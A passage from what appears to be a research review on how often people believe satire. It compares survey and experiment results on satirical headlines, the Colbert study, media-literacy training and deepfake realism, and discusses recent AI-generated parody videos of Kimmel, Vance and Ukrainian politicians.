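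Some headlines were also much harder to judge than others. Two raters were both wrong on 8% of the Onion headlines, but that figure would have been about 4% or 5% if every headline had fooled people 21% of the time. This fits the Ohio State result that belief varied a lot from claim to claim. People are probably worse at recognizing satire in daily life than they were in the game, because the players had chosen a game about satirical headlines and knew that some were jokes, whereas somebody scrolling through a news feed isn't looking for satire.

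Bedard and Schoenthaler, then students at Colorado State University-Pueblo, showed 382 people screenshots of social media posts, with the headline and picture as a user would see them, and asked them to sort the posts into categories. Respondents categorized the satirical posts correctly only 46.5% of the time, although 69.4% thought they could recognize satire. The students recruited respondents mostly through their own social media contacts and some email lists, so the sample does not represent the public.

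These scores measure satire recognition and understanding of the terms, not literal belief, so they don't show that satire fooled more than half of the participants. Someone who called a satirical post "fake news" got it wrong but didn't believe the story. Some of the errors come from confusion about the terms. In a focus group, one young participant classified a Smithsonian magazine post about Mount Everest as satire because "it seems like click bait."

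The only large source for comparing countries is *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries. In the survey, 40,765 people in 21 countries judged whether statements were true or false. The statements looked like social media posts, with a picture and the label "News". Six of the 66 statements came from satire, on health, the environment and international affairs. People judged the satire true 29% of the time, less often than any other kind of false content. The figure ranged from 18% in Finland to 43% in Brazil, the widest gap between countries for any type of content.

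The 29% is also hard to interpret as a measure of belief. Respondents had to choose "true" or "false", so someone with no idea had an even chance of being counted as fooled. If 42% of the answers came from people who knew the claim was false and the rest were random guesses, we would expect 29% to be wrong even if nobody believed the claim. The OECD also removed the source and added a label that satire would not normally carry. Its survey is therefore a poor test of satire on its own website, though a better one of satire reposted without its source. On average, people aged 65 and over did 10 points better than the youngest adults at spotting the satire, contrary to the common view that older people are more easily fooled online.

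Differences between the audiences may not fully explain the gap between Finland and Brazil. The OECD tested the claims in English on Americans before translating them, and a joke can lose its tone in translation. Brazilians also scored lowest on all types of content combined, so the gap may have less to do with satire than with judging news in general.

There is less evidence on video. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, invented a scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren and presented it to Americans in different forms, including a skit with an impersonator. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* gives deception rates of 42% for the deepfake video, 44% for fake audio and 42% for text, but none for the skit, the version closest to video parody. Even a rate for it would be a poor guide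 to satire, because the researchers made the skit to test reactions to a fake scandal, whereas a real comedy sketch appears as part of a familiar show.

| Study | What people saw | Result for satire | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulsen and colleagues | Plain statements of satirical claims | 7% | Answering "definitely true", sincerely or not |
| West and Horvitz | Onion headlines as published | About 21% of guesses | Guessing that a serious outlet published it |
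| Bedard and Schoenthaler | Screenshots of satirical posts | 53.5% | Any wrong category, including "fake news" |
| Lesher and colleagues | Satirical claims as posts labelled "News" | 29% (Finland 18%, Brazil 43%) | Choosing "true" when the only other option is "false" |

These figures don't show that people misread screenshots more often than headlines. Most of the variation could come from the questions.

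Research on *The Colbert Report* examined which opinions viewers attributed to Colbert, not whether they believed a false event had happened. Searches found no figures from 2025 or 2026 for how often audiences believe satirical headlines, memes, television clips or short videos, though such figures may exist. Recent work on satire has tended to test software instead. *WISE* (2025) covers programs that distinguish satire from fake news, and Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, had AI models explain satirical articles. The models identified satirical devices more accurately in an American source than in an Australian one. The study did not test human readers, so it does not show whether they also do worse with satire from abroad.

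### What would settle it

To better measure how often people believe satire, researchers could ask a random sample of adults for permission to record what appears in their feeds, then question them about satirical items soon after they saw them. This would show what share of the people who saw an item in everyday use believed it, which none of the studies above can do. The items should also be a fair sample of the satire people see, because the Ohio State team studied only the most popular stories, which may be the most believable.

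Survey questions need to measure literal belief separately from satire recognition. One would ask whether the event happened, with "don't know" as an option, and another would ask what the item's creator was trying to do. The belief question would come first because people who have already heard the word "satire" will start looking for jokes.

To account for expressive responding, the same survey should include invented claims that help each party about as much as the satirical ones do. It could also pay a small sum for correct answers, so that people lose money if they answer to support their side. Researchers need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 4% versus 7% at the usual 5% significance level. A reliable figure for a single joke would therefore need more people than the whole Ohio State regression sample.

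Finally, the researchers could randomly assign people to see the original item, the same item without its source, or a plain paraphrase. Comparing the groups would settle Mann's complaint by showing how much the rewording inflated the Ohio State figures. It would also show how much more often people believe satire when it is reposted without its source. Asking the same questions about a headline, a late-night sketch and an eight-second AI video would make the rates comparable across formats.

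## Why people miss the joke

In the Ohio State survey, belief varied widely from one satirical claim to the next. Some jokes are harder to get than others. To understand political satire, a viewer has to know about the event behind it, know what would be normal in that situation, notice that the satire departs from it, and conclude that somebody is joking. Nieman Lab's *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019), a reprint of the Ohio State team's article from that year, lists the first three steps. The last comes from research on how people understand jokes, which Poulsen and colleagues use to describe a reader who sees that a story deviates from other accounts and concludes that it is meant as humour.

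### Where each step fails

Satire usually mixes an invented event with a real one, and the reader has to know which is which. The Babylon Bee's story about Bernie Sanders and the Morehouse College debts builds on a real gift. Readers who have never heard of the gift can't tell which part is invented, and those who have can still be fooled because the true part makes the rest sound like a follow-up report.

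AI models have the same difficulty. Gupta and colleagues asked four small models to explain 1,000 satirical articles, and the models often repeated the invented characters and events as fact instead of naming the real target of the satire. Two far more capable models, tested on 100 of the Australian articles, scored more than twice as high at naming the target. These results aren't evidence about human readers, but they fit the idea that satirical articles often leave out the fact that makes them funny.

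Some satire is obviously far from normal. The Bee once reported that Trump had put Joe Biden in charge of airport security because of his "skill getting inappropriately close to people". Anyone who knows that the two men were rivals will immediately doubt it. But people's sense of what is normal can shift. Poulsen and colleagues point out that the Washington Post counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims by Trump during his first presidency, and that both parties constantly express outrage at each other's actions, so an outrageous invention may not stand out. They suggest this as a possible reason people misread satire, but did not test it.

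Noticing the mismatch also takes some effort. In *Investigating satirical discourse processing and comprehension* (Skalicky, 2019), 61 people read articles from The Onion and real reports from the website Science Daily, then wrote down what each text meant. About half were not native English speakers. Participants' enjoyment of difficult thinking affected how long they spent on the satirical texts. Whether they understood the satire depended on their language background and on how sincere the text seemed. So effort may be necessary for understanding satire, but it probably isn't sufficient.

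People may also stop checking a claim because it feels familiar. Lin (2022), in *Medium of mass misinformation*, showed 110 people a mix of real and satirical headlines and asked how interesting each one was. Two days later, they rated the truth of some of those headlines and some new ones on a six-point scale. They rated headlines they had seen before 0.19 points higher on average, with about the same increase for satirical headlines as for real ones. The effect is small, but it came from a single exposure, and a popular joke can appear in someone's feed many times.

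Finally, a viewer can notice that something is off but take it for a mistake, a lie, or proof of how extreme the other side has become. Lin describes an American politician who, in 2012, attacked the reproductive health organization Planned Parenthood for building an eight-billion-dollar "Abortionplex". He had read a months-old satirical article. The price alone should have seemed strange, but a person who already thinks the worst of an organization can believe it is doing something terrible without suspecting a joke.

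A regular reader of The Onion can skip most of these steps but may still need the background to see what the joke is about.

### Humour markers and reposting

Humour markers are features that signal joking intent, such as laughter, exaggeration or a known comic source. Poulsen and colleagues note that satirical articles have fewer of them than other kinds of satire, because an article has no audience laughing at the punchline, as a satirical news programme often does. Many publishers state on their websites that their stories are fictional, but that only helps people who visit the website.

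The table compares four formats. It is a rough sketch of what is typical, and there are plenty of exceptions.

| Format | Usual humour markers | What a repost can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical article | Absurd headline, name of the site, notice elsewhere on the site | The site's name, the notice and everything below the headline |
| Television satire | Studio laughter, familiar performer, surrounding show | The show and, in a short cut, the laughter |
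| Short AI video | Absurd lines, title, account name, sometimes visible flaws | The title and the account name |
| Meme | Clash between picture and caption, familiar template | The post or conversation that it was answering |

Television satire keeps more of its markers than other formats when it is reposted, because viewers can still see the performer's face. A realistic AI video without its title leaves viewers with only the content to go on, but so does a satirical article without its source. This is one reason to doubt that realistic video creates an entirely new problem.

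Memes and comments often depend on context that isn't in the post. In *FanChuan*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied social media posts that imitate a position opposite to the poster's own, often for humour or provocation, and noted that spotting them often depends on context. A sarcastic comment under an article may be obvious to people who have read the article, but a screenshot of the comment alone looks like a sincere opinion.

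Reposting can also add misleading context, as happened with the real pictures of Macron wiping his hands. It can add a marker too, such as Musk's laughing emoji, although the emoji did not make clear whether he was laughing at a parody or at something Harris had really said.

Markers also differ in how much information they give. Studio laughter shows that something is funny, but not who the target is. When the National Organization for Marriage, an American group opposed to same-sex marriage, ran an ad about a gathering storm, Stephen Colbert answered with his own ad warning of "a giant, gay storm", and his audience laughed. According to WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, the organization's president, Maggie Gallagher, wrote that she was now sure Colbert was a "double agent", a real conservative who only pretended to be playing one, though she may have been joking.

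### Partisanship and the Colbert study

Gallagher's reading was close to one that LaMarre, Landreville and Beam had tested on students in *The Irony of Satire* (2009). They argued that Colbert's style left viewers unusually free to choose what he meant. Jon Stewart, who hosted *The Daily Show*, commented on his own jokes, stepped in and out of character and laughed at himself, while Colbert rarely broke character. They predicted that without cues like Stewart's, people would interpret the jokes to suit their politics.

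The participants were 332 undergraduates from communication courses at a large Midwestern university in the United States, who were offered extra credit. They watched a three-minute online clip in which Colbert interviewed Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host. He introduced her as a "super liberal lefty", said that conservatives were right and liberals wrong, and argued with her about journalists who travelled with American troops in Iraq. Afterwards the students rated statements such as that Colbert "pretends to be joking but really means what he says", and placed their own politics on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative.

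The more conservative the students were, the more they thought that Colbert meant what he said about liberals, that he personally disliked liberal ideas, and that he was socially conservative. Ratings of his social conservatism rose by 0.119 points for each step toward the conservative end of the political scale, so a very conservative student would rate him about 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than a very liberal one. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny.

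Journalists widely reported that conservatives did not realize Colbert was joking. LaMarre told WNYC Studios that this was wrong, and that conservatives knew they were watching satire but thought its real target was liberals. They did not necessarily believe that any false event had happened, but most misunderstood whom Colbert was criticizing, which a "satire" label would not have corrected.

LaMarre and colleagues attribute the difference to motivation, meaning that people see what supports their own side. Their own example suggests another explanation. In a 2007 interview about global warming, Colbert asked what was wrong with melting ice, since "maybe now Greenland will actually turn green". The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh had seriously argued that a green Greenland would be a good thing. A conservative who had heard Limbaugh say so might take Colbert's line as an ordinary opinion,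 even without wanting to see support for their own side. They would miss the exaggeration because their idea of a normal opinion differed from Colbert's.

The study can't separate these explanations. Everyone watched the same clip, and no comparison group saw Stewart, or Colbert out of character, so the study didn't test whether the deadpan style was responsible. Only about 14% of the students (about 46) called themselves Republicans. The students were also far more familiar with Colbert than the general public, and nearly all had watched his show at least sometimes. Ideology explained only a modest part of the variation in whether students thought he was serious. Background factors such as age, sex and viewing habits accounted for 17% of it, and adding ideology raised this to 23%.

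Women were also more likely than men to think that Colbert meant what he said. That gap was about as large as the gap between students four points apart on the seven-point ideology scale, and a theory about political motives doesn't explain it.

LaMarre and colleagues also found that students who thought Colbert supported the use of embedded journalists tended to support it themselves, and suggested that misreading him might strengthen people's views. But the students answered both questions in the same survey, so those who already supported embedded reporting may instead have assumed that a comedian they liked agreed with them.

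A 1974 study by Vidmar and Rokeach found the same pattern as the 2009 study. It looked at *All in the Family*, a 1970s American sitcom that mocked a bigoted character called Archie Bunker. Viewers who shared his views thought he made legitimate points. The New Republic's *Watching Colbert Makes People More Conservative* reports that prejudiced and unprejudiced viewers found the show equally funny, and describes the difference as laughing with Archie or laughing at him. Finding the effect in two studies of different shows, 35 years apart, makes it more likely to be real, but both studies are about long-running characters who never explain themselves.

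Searches found no direct replication of the Colbert study. LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues (2014), in *Humor Works in Funny Ways*, instead studied how the tone of satire affects the way people process it. The most serious challenge to the idea that people always see what they want to see in satire comes from the Ohio State survey, where respondents were better at rejecting satirical claims that helped their own party than neutral ones.

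The two results may be compatible. A comedian's private opinions are harder to look up than a news event, so the Colbert study left more room for wishful thinking. Its result therefore supports the idea that partisans disagree about what a joke means, but gives much less reason to expect them to mistake an AI video of a fake speech for a real one.

### Can people learn to recognize satire?

Calls for media literacy conflate several kinds of knowledge that help at different steps in recognizing satire. Someone can follow politics closely without having heard of The Babylon Bee, or know how to check a source but have no feel for irony. Nicolaï (2025), in *Five theses on humor literacy in the public sphere*, uses the term "humor literacy", which at least separates understanding jokes from knowing how news works.

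Knowing the source may help people recognize satire. In the Colbert study, students who had watched more of his show were less likely to think he meant what he said, even after the researchers accounted for the students' politics. Watching the show may have taught them how his satire worked, or students who already got the joke may have watched more.

The evidence on political knowledge is indirect. In the Ohio State data, people with more education and more interest in politics believed false claims slightly less, but this result covers falsehoods in general, not satire in particular. General news literacy could help or hinder people in recognizing satire. Poulsen and colleagues point out that regular news readers know more about events but are also used to trusting the format that satirical articles copy. In their data, frequent use of online news went with slightly more skepticism towards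 satirical claims than towards other falsehoods.

Rucynski and Prichard (2019), in *The Methodological Challenge of Incorporating Humor Competency Training*, came closer to measuring the ability to recognize satire. They had 120 Japanese university students and 90 American students rate 24 headlines on a scale from satire to real news. Each headline appeared with the opening of its article, laid out like a link on social media. Twelve were satire and twelve were real but odd, such as a story about a driver who put a seatbelt on his beer but not on three children.

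The Japanese students found it much harder to identify the satire. One likely reason is that they were reading in a second language. Another is that satire of this kind is relatively rare in Japan, so some students may not have considered that a news story could be a joke. Unfamiliarity with American events was probably not the main problem, because the Japanese students also struggled with the half of the stories that came from English-language sites in Japan.

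In a second experiment, some of the Japanese students had two training sessions during their course, where they got tips on identifying satirical news and could work on examples with classmates. On a test in the final lesson, they did significantly better than a control group without training. The control group did not significantly improve, so the trained students' gains were not just the result of taking a similar test twice.

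Whether these students became better at telling satire from news, or only more suspicious, depends on how they did on the odd but true stories. A student who called everything satire would get all twelve satirical items right and all twelve real ones wrong, for a score of half. So as long as Rucynski and Prichard's score counts both kinds equally, a higher score means that students got better at telling them apart. But their abstract gives only an overall result, and a group could improve a lot on satire while getting slightly worse on real news. To rule out increased suspicion completely, researchers should report the two halves separately.

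A bare warning seems to do less than training. In a second experiment with 206 people, Lin told half of them at the start that some of the headlines were satirical and false. Two days later, the warning had made no difference to how true they rated the headlines, and familiar headlines still seemed truer. The warning made people neither better at spotting satire nor more suspicious in general. Perhaps they had forgotten it by then, or the headlines had already put them on guard. In Lin's first experiment, even without a warning, people rated the real headlines 3.37 on average, slightly on the "false" side of a six-point scale.

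On this evidence, training probably teaches people to tell satire from news rather than just making them doubt everything. But the evidence comes from Japanese students reading headlines in English classes, soon after their training. None of these experiments tested whether people recognize a joke in a realistic video while scrolling.

### A worked example in odds

An example with invented numbers shows how the signs could work together and when losing one should matter. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking that a typical political clip has an 80% chance of being real, or odds of 4 to 1.

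Each sign of a joke then lowers the viewer's odds that the clip is real. Wildly absurd content divides the odds by 20, because the viewer thinks such absurdity is 20 times as common in clips that aren't real as in clips that are. Visible fakery, such as a face that moves wrongly, divides them by 5, and a known comic source divides them by 10. With all three signs, odds of 4 to 1 fall to 4 ÷ (20 × 5 × 10), or 0.004 to 1, so the viewer gives the clip about a 0.4% chance of being real.

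Once better AI removes the visible fakery, the odds are 4 ÷ (20 × 10), or 0.02 to 1, which is a chance of about 2%. That is five times as high as before, but the absurdity and the source are enough on their own to keep it very low.

In mild satire, the politician says something only slightly out of character, which divides the odds that the clip is real by 2 instead of 20. When somebody has also reposted the clip without its source, the chance that it is real is 29% if the fakery is visible and 67% if it isn't.

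| Clip | With visible fakery | Without visible fakery |
|---|---|---|
| Wildly absurd, known comic source | 0.4% | 2% |
| Wildly absurd, source removed | 4% | 17% |
| Mild, known comic source | 4% | 17% |
| Mild, source removed | 29% | 67% |

Removing the visible signs of fakery multiplies the odds that a viewer believes the clip by 5 in every row. This raises the probability of belief by less than 2 percentage points in the first row, but by 38 in the last, where a viewer who mostly doubted the clip now mostly believes it.

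These are the odds that the clip is real, so they describe literal belief and not satire recognition.

The same item can belong in different rows for different people. For example, where Dawn O'Brien's AI image of Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor belongs depends on whether the viewer knows the governor's party. Political knowledge makes absurdity a stronger clue that an item is satire, and knowledge of comedians does the same for the source. General suspicion instead lowers the starting odds that an item is real. If a viewer starts at 1 to 1, the chance they give the worst-case item of being real falls from 67% to 33%, but the chance they give an ordinary real clip also falls, from 80% to 50%.

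The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but they probably overlap. Somebody who knows that a clip comes from a comedian already expects it to be absurd, so they learn little more from the absurdity. If absurdity and source together divided the odds by 40 instead of 200, the chance in the first row would rise from 2% with visible fakery to 9% without it. Realism would then matter more than the table shows, though still far less than in the last row.

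The calculation also treats a flawless picture as no evidence either way, but viewers who still expect fakes to look fake may take it as a sign that the clip is real. If that doubled the odds of the clip being real, the mild clip without its source would be back at 80%, the same as if the viewer had noticed nothing odd about it.

The prediction would be much the same if all the numbers were different. Realism should matter most for mild satire separated from its source, and least for wildly absurd satire from a famous comedian. If experiments find that realism adds as many believers in the second case as in the first, this account of how people recognize satire is wrong.

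## Whether realism makes mistakes more common

The odds example implies that realism should matter most for mild satire shared without its source. This requires that people mistake realistic AI video for real footage, and that the mistake makes them more likely to believe what it shows. Researchers have often tested whether people can spot AI video, but they have rarely tested how failing to spot it affects what people believe, and almost never with jokes.

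### How well people spot AI video

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 short silent clips each (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real footage of everyday scenes, and half came from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and did about as well on AI clips as on real ones. Many misjudged their own skill. The weakest quarter of participants predicted they would get 59% right but got 45%.

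In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) report a similar overall score, 60%, for 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. Viewers recognized 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those Veo 3 had produced from a written prompt alone, which is worse than chance. There were only six text-to-video clips, each the best of several attempts, so the 43% may partly reflect that selection.

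Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, ran a much larger test with far fewer people. Twenty reviewers assessed about 16,000 generated clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, with three judgements per clip. They called the clips generated 60.3% of the time and real 33.9% of the time, and were uncertain about the rest. They correctly identified 68.6% of clips from the four open-source generators but 52.9% from the five closed-source ones, and 40.7% from one of those, Seedance 2.0. All 20 reviewers did worse on the closed-source group.

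In all three studies, people knew that they were looking for AI, but someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for it. Amacher, Banner and colleagues tried to imitate that situation in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a Utah Valley University report from June 2026. They told 632 Americans that the study was about how people form opinions from short videos. Each participant watched one video, genuine or AI-generated, arguing for or against a fictional housing measure. The researchers mentioned only afterwards that it might be a deepfake. Of those who had watched an AI version, 58.7% thought it was real, 16.4% identified it as AI-generated, and about a quarter were unsure.

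Participants were nearly as unsure about the genuine videos as about the fakes, so those figures may not mean that the fakes were extraordinarily convincing. Across both kinds, 56.5% of guesses were "real" and 19.3% were "deepfake". If half the participants saw each kind, about 54% of those who watched a genuine video thought it was real and about 22% called it a deepfake, which is slightly more than the share who called a fake video a deepfake. Participants seem to have assumed out of habit that video is real, and to have had almost no ability to tell the two kinds apart.

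| Study | What the clips showed | AI clips called AI | Real clips called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature scenes | 43% (text-to-video), 79% (animated stills) | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | Wars, disasters and emergencies | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Amacher and colleagues | Speaker on a housing measure | 16.4% | About 54% (estimated) |

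None of these clips was satire, so the table doesn't measure how often people take satire literally. It does show that visible flaws now help viewers spot fakes only a little, and less with the best generators.

### Keeping the words and changing the realism

To measure how realism affects belief, researchers need to keep the message the same and change only how authentic it looks or sounds. A few have done so, though not with satire.

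*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether realism makes mistakes more common. The researchers turned 16 made-up speeches attributed to Trump and Biden into lip-synced videos, once with a voice actor and once with a cloned voice. The 302 participants, who also saw real speeches, failed to identify 17% of the fakes with the actor and 28% of those with the clone, although the words were the same. Taken individually, only 5 of the 16 speeches showed a statistically significant increase in errors.

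Another of their experiments used real footage of Trump and Biden speeches, with the audio either in the politician's own voice or re-recorded by an actor. Participants identified the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, and about 75% of the time when the same recording accompanied the footage. The footage contained no evidence that the voice was authentic, but it made people more willing to accept it.

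Both results suggest that realism increases the share of people who believe a fake, by around ten percentage points when they are on the lookout for fakes. Other evidence from the same paper limits how large this effect could get. Participants in one experiment told real speeches from invented ones 57% of the time with only a transcript, and about 86% of the time with video and sound. The picture and sound helped because the fakes had flaws. Once the flaws are gone, viewers have only the words to judge by, as readers of written satire do. On that view, perfect realism would make video about as easy to misread as text, and easier only if people trust what they see more than what they read.

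Barari, Lucas and Munger's 2020 experiment, with 5,724 participants, tested the fake Warren scandal in an imitation Facebook feed. It deceived the same share of people whether it appeared as a deepfake or as text. *Face/Off*, a 2023 study of false memories, found a similar result with a less political subject, film remakes that do not exist. Participants learned about the remakes through either a deepfake clip or text. Of those who had seen the clip, 40% remembered the invented remake of *The Shining*, compared with 39% of those who had only read about it.

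Barari's experiment is dated, because the video tools of 2020 were much worse than today's. Groh and colleagues also suggested that his team's clips might have been easy to see through because some viewers may have noticed comic timing or facial expressions that hinted at satire. When they retested those deepfakes alongside their own serious ones voiced by actors, people spotted 83% of each set. If comic cues had helped much, the comic clips should have been easier to spot. The comparison is loose, though, because the two sets differed in quality and some of the older clips openly discussed synthetic media. The two Trump fakes in the older set were the easiest of all, at 97%.

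Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, studied how visible flaws affect a video's credibility. In 2023 they had 365 Americans watch a seven-minute lesson about viruses. Some saw the original recording, and others saw it with an AI-generated face, an AI-generated voice or both. On a seven-point scale, people rated the credibility of the original at 6.18 and of the version with both at 5.64. Changing only the face or only the voice made no reliable difference. In a separate study, a ghostly double image laid over the recording without AI lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8.

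Flaws make people doubt a video, and better AI would presumably remove that penalty. But the penalty was only about half a point, and the fully synthetic version remained highly credible. The lesson was also true, so the experiment shows flaws making people a little more skeptical of accurate information. An Austrian study suggests that flaws gave people only weak protection from false information even before generators improved. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, gave 802 people the same false message about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as a deepfake, as a crudely edited video or as a genuine clip with a misleading caption. Participants found the deepfake and the crude edit low in credibility, but both still left them with a false belief.

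*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) found a strong link between realism and belief in false headlines, but realism may not have caused the belief. In the study, 212 Americans rated 40 pictures and their headlines, half of which were false headlines written to match AI images. For each extra point of realism people saw in an image, they believed the false headline 0.36 points more, on scales from 0 to 10. But each headline had its own picture and the same people rated both, so people who found a story likely may have judged its picture more realistic for that reason. This is weaker evidence than the research on cloned voices, where the researchers chose what changed.

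### How much depends on the words

The words in a deepfake seem to matter more than how polished it looks. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, commissioned three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House of Representatives, all made from the same real footage. In one, she called for Democrats and Republicans to come closer together, much as she had in reality. In another she attacked her own party, and in the third she praised her opponents. In a July 2022 survey, the researchers randomly assigned 601 Americans to watch one of these or a genuine video, then asked for their thoughts without mentioning fakes.

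The researchers coded 69.6% of responses to the plausible video as accepting it as authentic, compared with 38.5% for the implausible videos. That 31-point gap is nearly three times what cloned voices added in Groh's experiment, but the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things.

People gave an artificial or manipulated look as a reason in 41.8% of cases for the implausible videos and in 15.6% for the plausible one, although the footage was the same. Apparently people look for flaws, or notice them, when the words have already made them suspicious. If so, realism and absurdity are not independent signs, although the odds example assumed they were. A flaw in a mild clip may go unnoticed, in which case removing it makes little difference to the viewer. People who doubted the plausible video mostly questioned Pelosi's sincerity. One thought she looked as if somebody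 had forced her to speak.

Barari's team saw the same pattern in their second task, in which the same participants sorted eight news videos into real and fake. According to WashU, only 21% recognized a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognized one in which Trump announced his resignation shortly before the election. Those clips also differed in quality, so the Pelosi study is the better test.

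This is partly reassuring for satire. Harris calling herself a "diversity hire" in Kohls's video is much closer in plausibility to the resignation than to the tax plan. But satire that copies a politician's ordinary manner and adds one sly exaggeration is closer to the tax plan, and most people accepted that kind of clip even when the technology was poor. The implausible Pelosi videos contained surprising political statements with no punchline to explain the surprise, and more than a third of viewers still accepted them.

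People also judge a clip by who shared it and whose side it helps. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzes the replies and finds that most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of comments raised the possibility of AI. Most of the distrust came from political disagreement with the story Gould told. Some accepted the recording as real but rejected what he said it proved.

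### Three recent cases

In August 2026, while the comedian Jimmy Kimmel was on his summer break, AI-generated videos of him delivering new monologues about Trump kept appearing online. NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) reported that some had hundreds of thousands of views, and quoted a viewer who wrote, "Thank you Jimmy for speaking the truth." There were similar fakes of Jon Stewart. Jed Rosenzweig, who edits the website LateNighter, thinks the fakes work because they are familiar. Kimmel jokes about Trump most nights, and clips of him fill people's feeds, so one more attracts no attention. The fakes are not especially good. The gestures are odd, and after about ten seconds Kimmel vanishes while the cloned voice continues over news footage.

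This mistake is unusual because a viewer who thanks Kimmel may understand that the monologue satirizes Trump but be wrong about who is speaking. A known comic source normally helps people recognize a joke, but here someone has forged the source. The harm would also be different, since people may credit Kimmel with opinions he never expressed or, because many Americans get news from late-night shows, trust a factual claim because they think his writers stand behind it. It is also unclear whether the people who make these videos intend them as satire. They did not answer NPR's questions, and Hany Farid suggested either ideology or advertising money as a motive.

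The second case is closer to ordinary political satire. On 20 September 2026 a TikTok account called @goodguy.ai posted a video of a fake JD Vance, by then vice president. The fake Vance introduces himself as "your buddy", admits that "things are bad", calls the war in Iran "stupid" and asks voters for a second chance. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the joke to a real interview published five days earlier, in which Vance listed the administration's successes and then asked voters to "give us another chance".

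The spoof takes a phrase Vance really used and replaces the boasting around it with a confession. Someone who had half-heard the real remark would have had reason to think the clip was genuine, but someone who knew the context would have seen what had changed. Other clues were the picture behind his head of a couch inside a heart, apparently a reference to an old false story about his memoir, and the TikTok account's label saying the video was AI-generated. About five hours later, an account on X reposted it with a caption that mentioned only its 2 million likes on TikTok.

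The third case is a Ukrainian TikTok channel that, from early 2023, posted comic videos in which soldiers at the front seemed to be well-known politicians such as Oleh Liashko and Yuriy Lutsenko. For *How easy it is to manipulate us*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty sorted by hand some 10,000 comments on the four most popular videos.

| What the comment suggested | Share |
|---|---|
| The commenter took the video at face value, for example by thanking the politician for his service | At least 20% |
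| The commenter accused the politician of staging the scene but didn't notice the fake face | 12% |
| The commenter got the joke | 23% |
| Short praise, possibly for the person who made the video | 4% |
| Impossible to tell | 41% |

Excluding the last two rows, people who believed the face was real account for 32 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or about 58%. The most striking are the 12% who pointed out clean hands and undamaged trees, and reminded others that Liashko had staged scenes before, but still believed they were watching him.

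The masks were crude. They barely blinked, and they slipped when the head moved. Viewers therefore made these mistakes without realistic video, and the better explanation is that a politician in uniform was believable in wartime Ukraine. TikTok had also shown the videos to people who had never heard of the channel, which had no description and no AI label. A YouTube channel that appears to belong to the same creator described its videos as mostly humorous and made with AI.

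Cases like these prove that some people take comic fakes for real. They can't show how common it is, mainly because nobody knows how many viewers understood the joke. If a video has a million viewers and 500 of them leave comments that take it seriously, those 500 could be nearly everyone it fooled or only a small fraction. Commenters are also not typical viewers, since someone moved by a politician's courage has more reason to write than someone who smiles and scrolls on. A few of the admiring comments may themselves be jokes, though Texty considered this and thought it unlikely to explain 2,000 of them.

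Such cases also make confusion seem more common than it is, because fact-checkers and reporters write about satire that seems to have misled people and rarely about parody that everyone understood. Finally, these cases include no comparison with less realistic formats. To blame realism for the comment thanking Kimmel, one would need to know how many people would have believed a written quote attributed to him, and Barari's results suggest that about as many might have.

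### Has politics become harder to exaggerate?

Another explanation, suggested by Poulsen and colleagues after their 2019 survey, is that outrageous satire may no longer stand out from real politics. If so, audiences will miss the joke in any medium.

Politicians have since blurred the difference further by circulating obvious fakes themselves. Paul Ingrassia, a political commentator, told Fortune (2024) that he had used the AI model Grok to make a picture of Trump emerging from a lion's den. Trump's social media account posted Ingrassia's newsletter with the image the same day. According to a London School of Economics commentary (2025), many political AI images, such as one of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a rainbow hijab, are not meant to convince anyone. Such images express a political attitude and rally people who share it. As they become common, AI in a political video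 becomes a weaker sign that a comedian made it, because the politician's own staff might have.

Researchers have also found that people disbelieve some real events. In Barari's sorting task, only 50% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats believed a genuine recording in which Barack Obama, unaware that a microphone was on, hinted to Russia's president at a deal after the election. It was the hardest real video to identify in Groh's retest too. West and Horvitz found that players of their headline game consistently mistook 10% of real headlines for satire. One was "Schlitz returns, drums up nostalgic drinkers", about a brand of beer, so the confusion isn't confined to politics.

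This explanation accounts for some mistakes that realism can't. People misread Babylon Bee headlines in 2019 without any deepfake, and the Ukrainian masks fooled people despite their flaws. But other results don't fit it. In autumn 2020, after almost four years of Trump's presidency, 89% of people still recognized his fake resignation. Two years later, implausible words still cut acceptance of the Pelosi videos almost in half. Absurdity was a strong signal then, but neither result shows whether it still is in 2026. Politics also can't explain why the same made-up speech fooled more people with a cloned voice than with an actor's.

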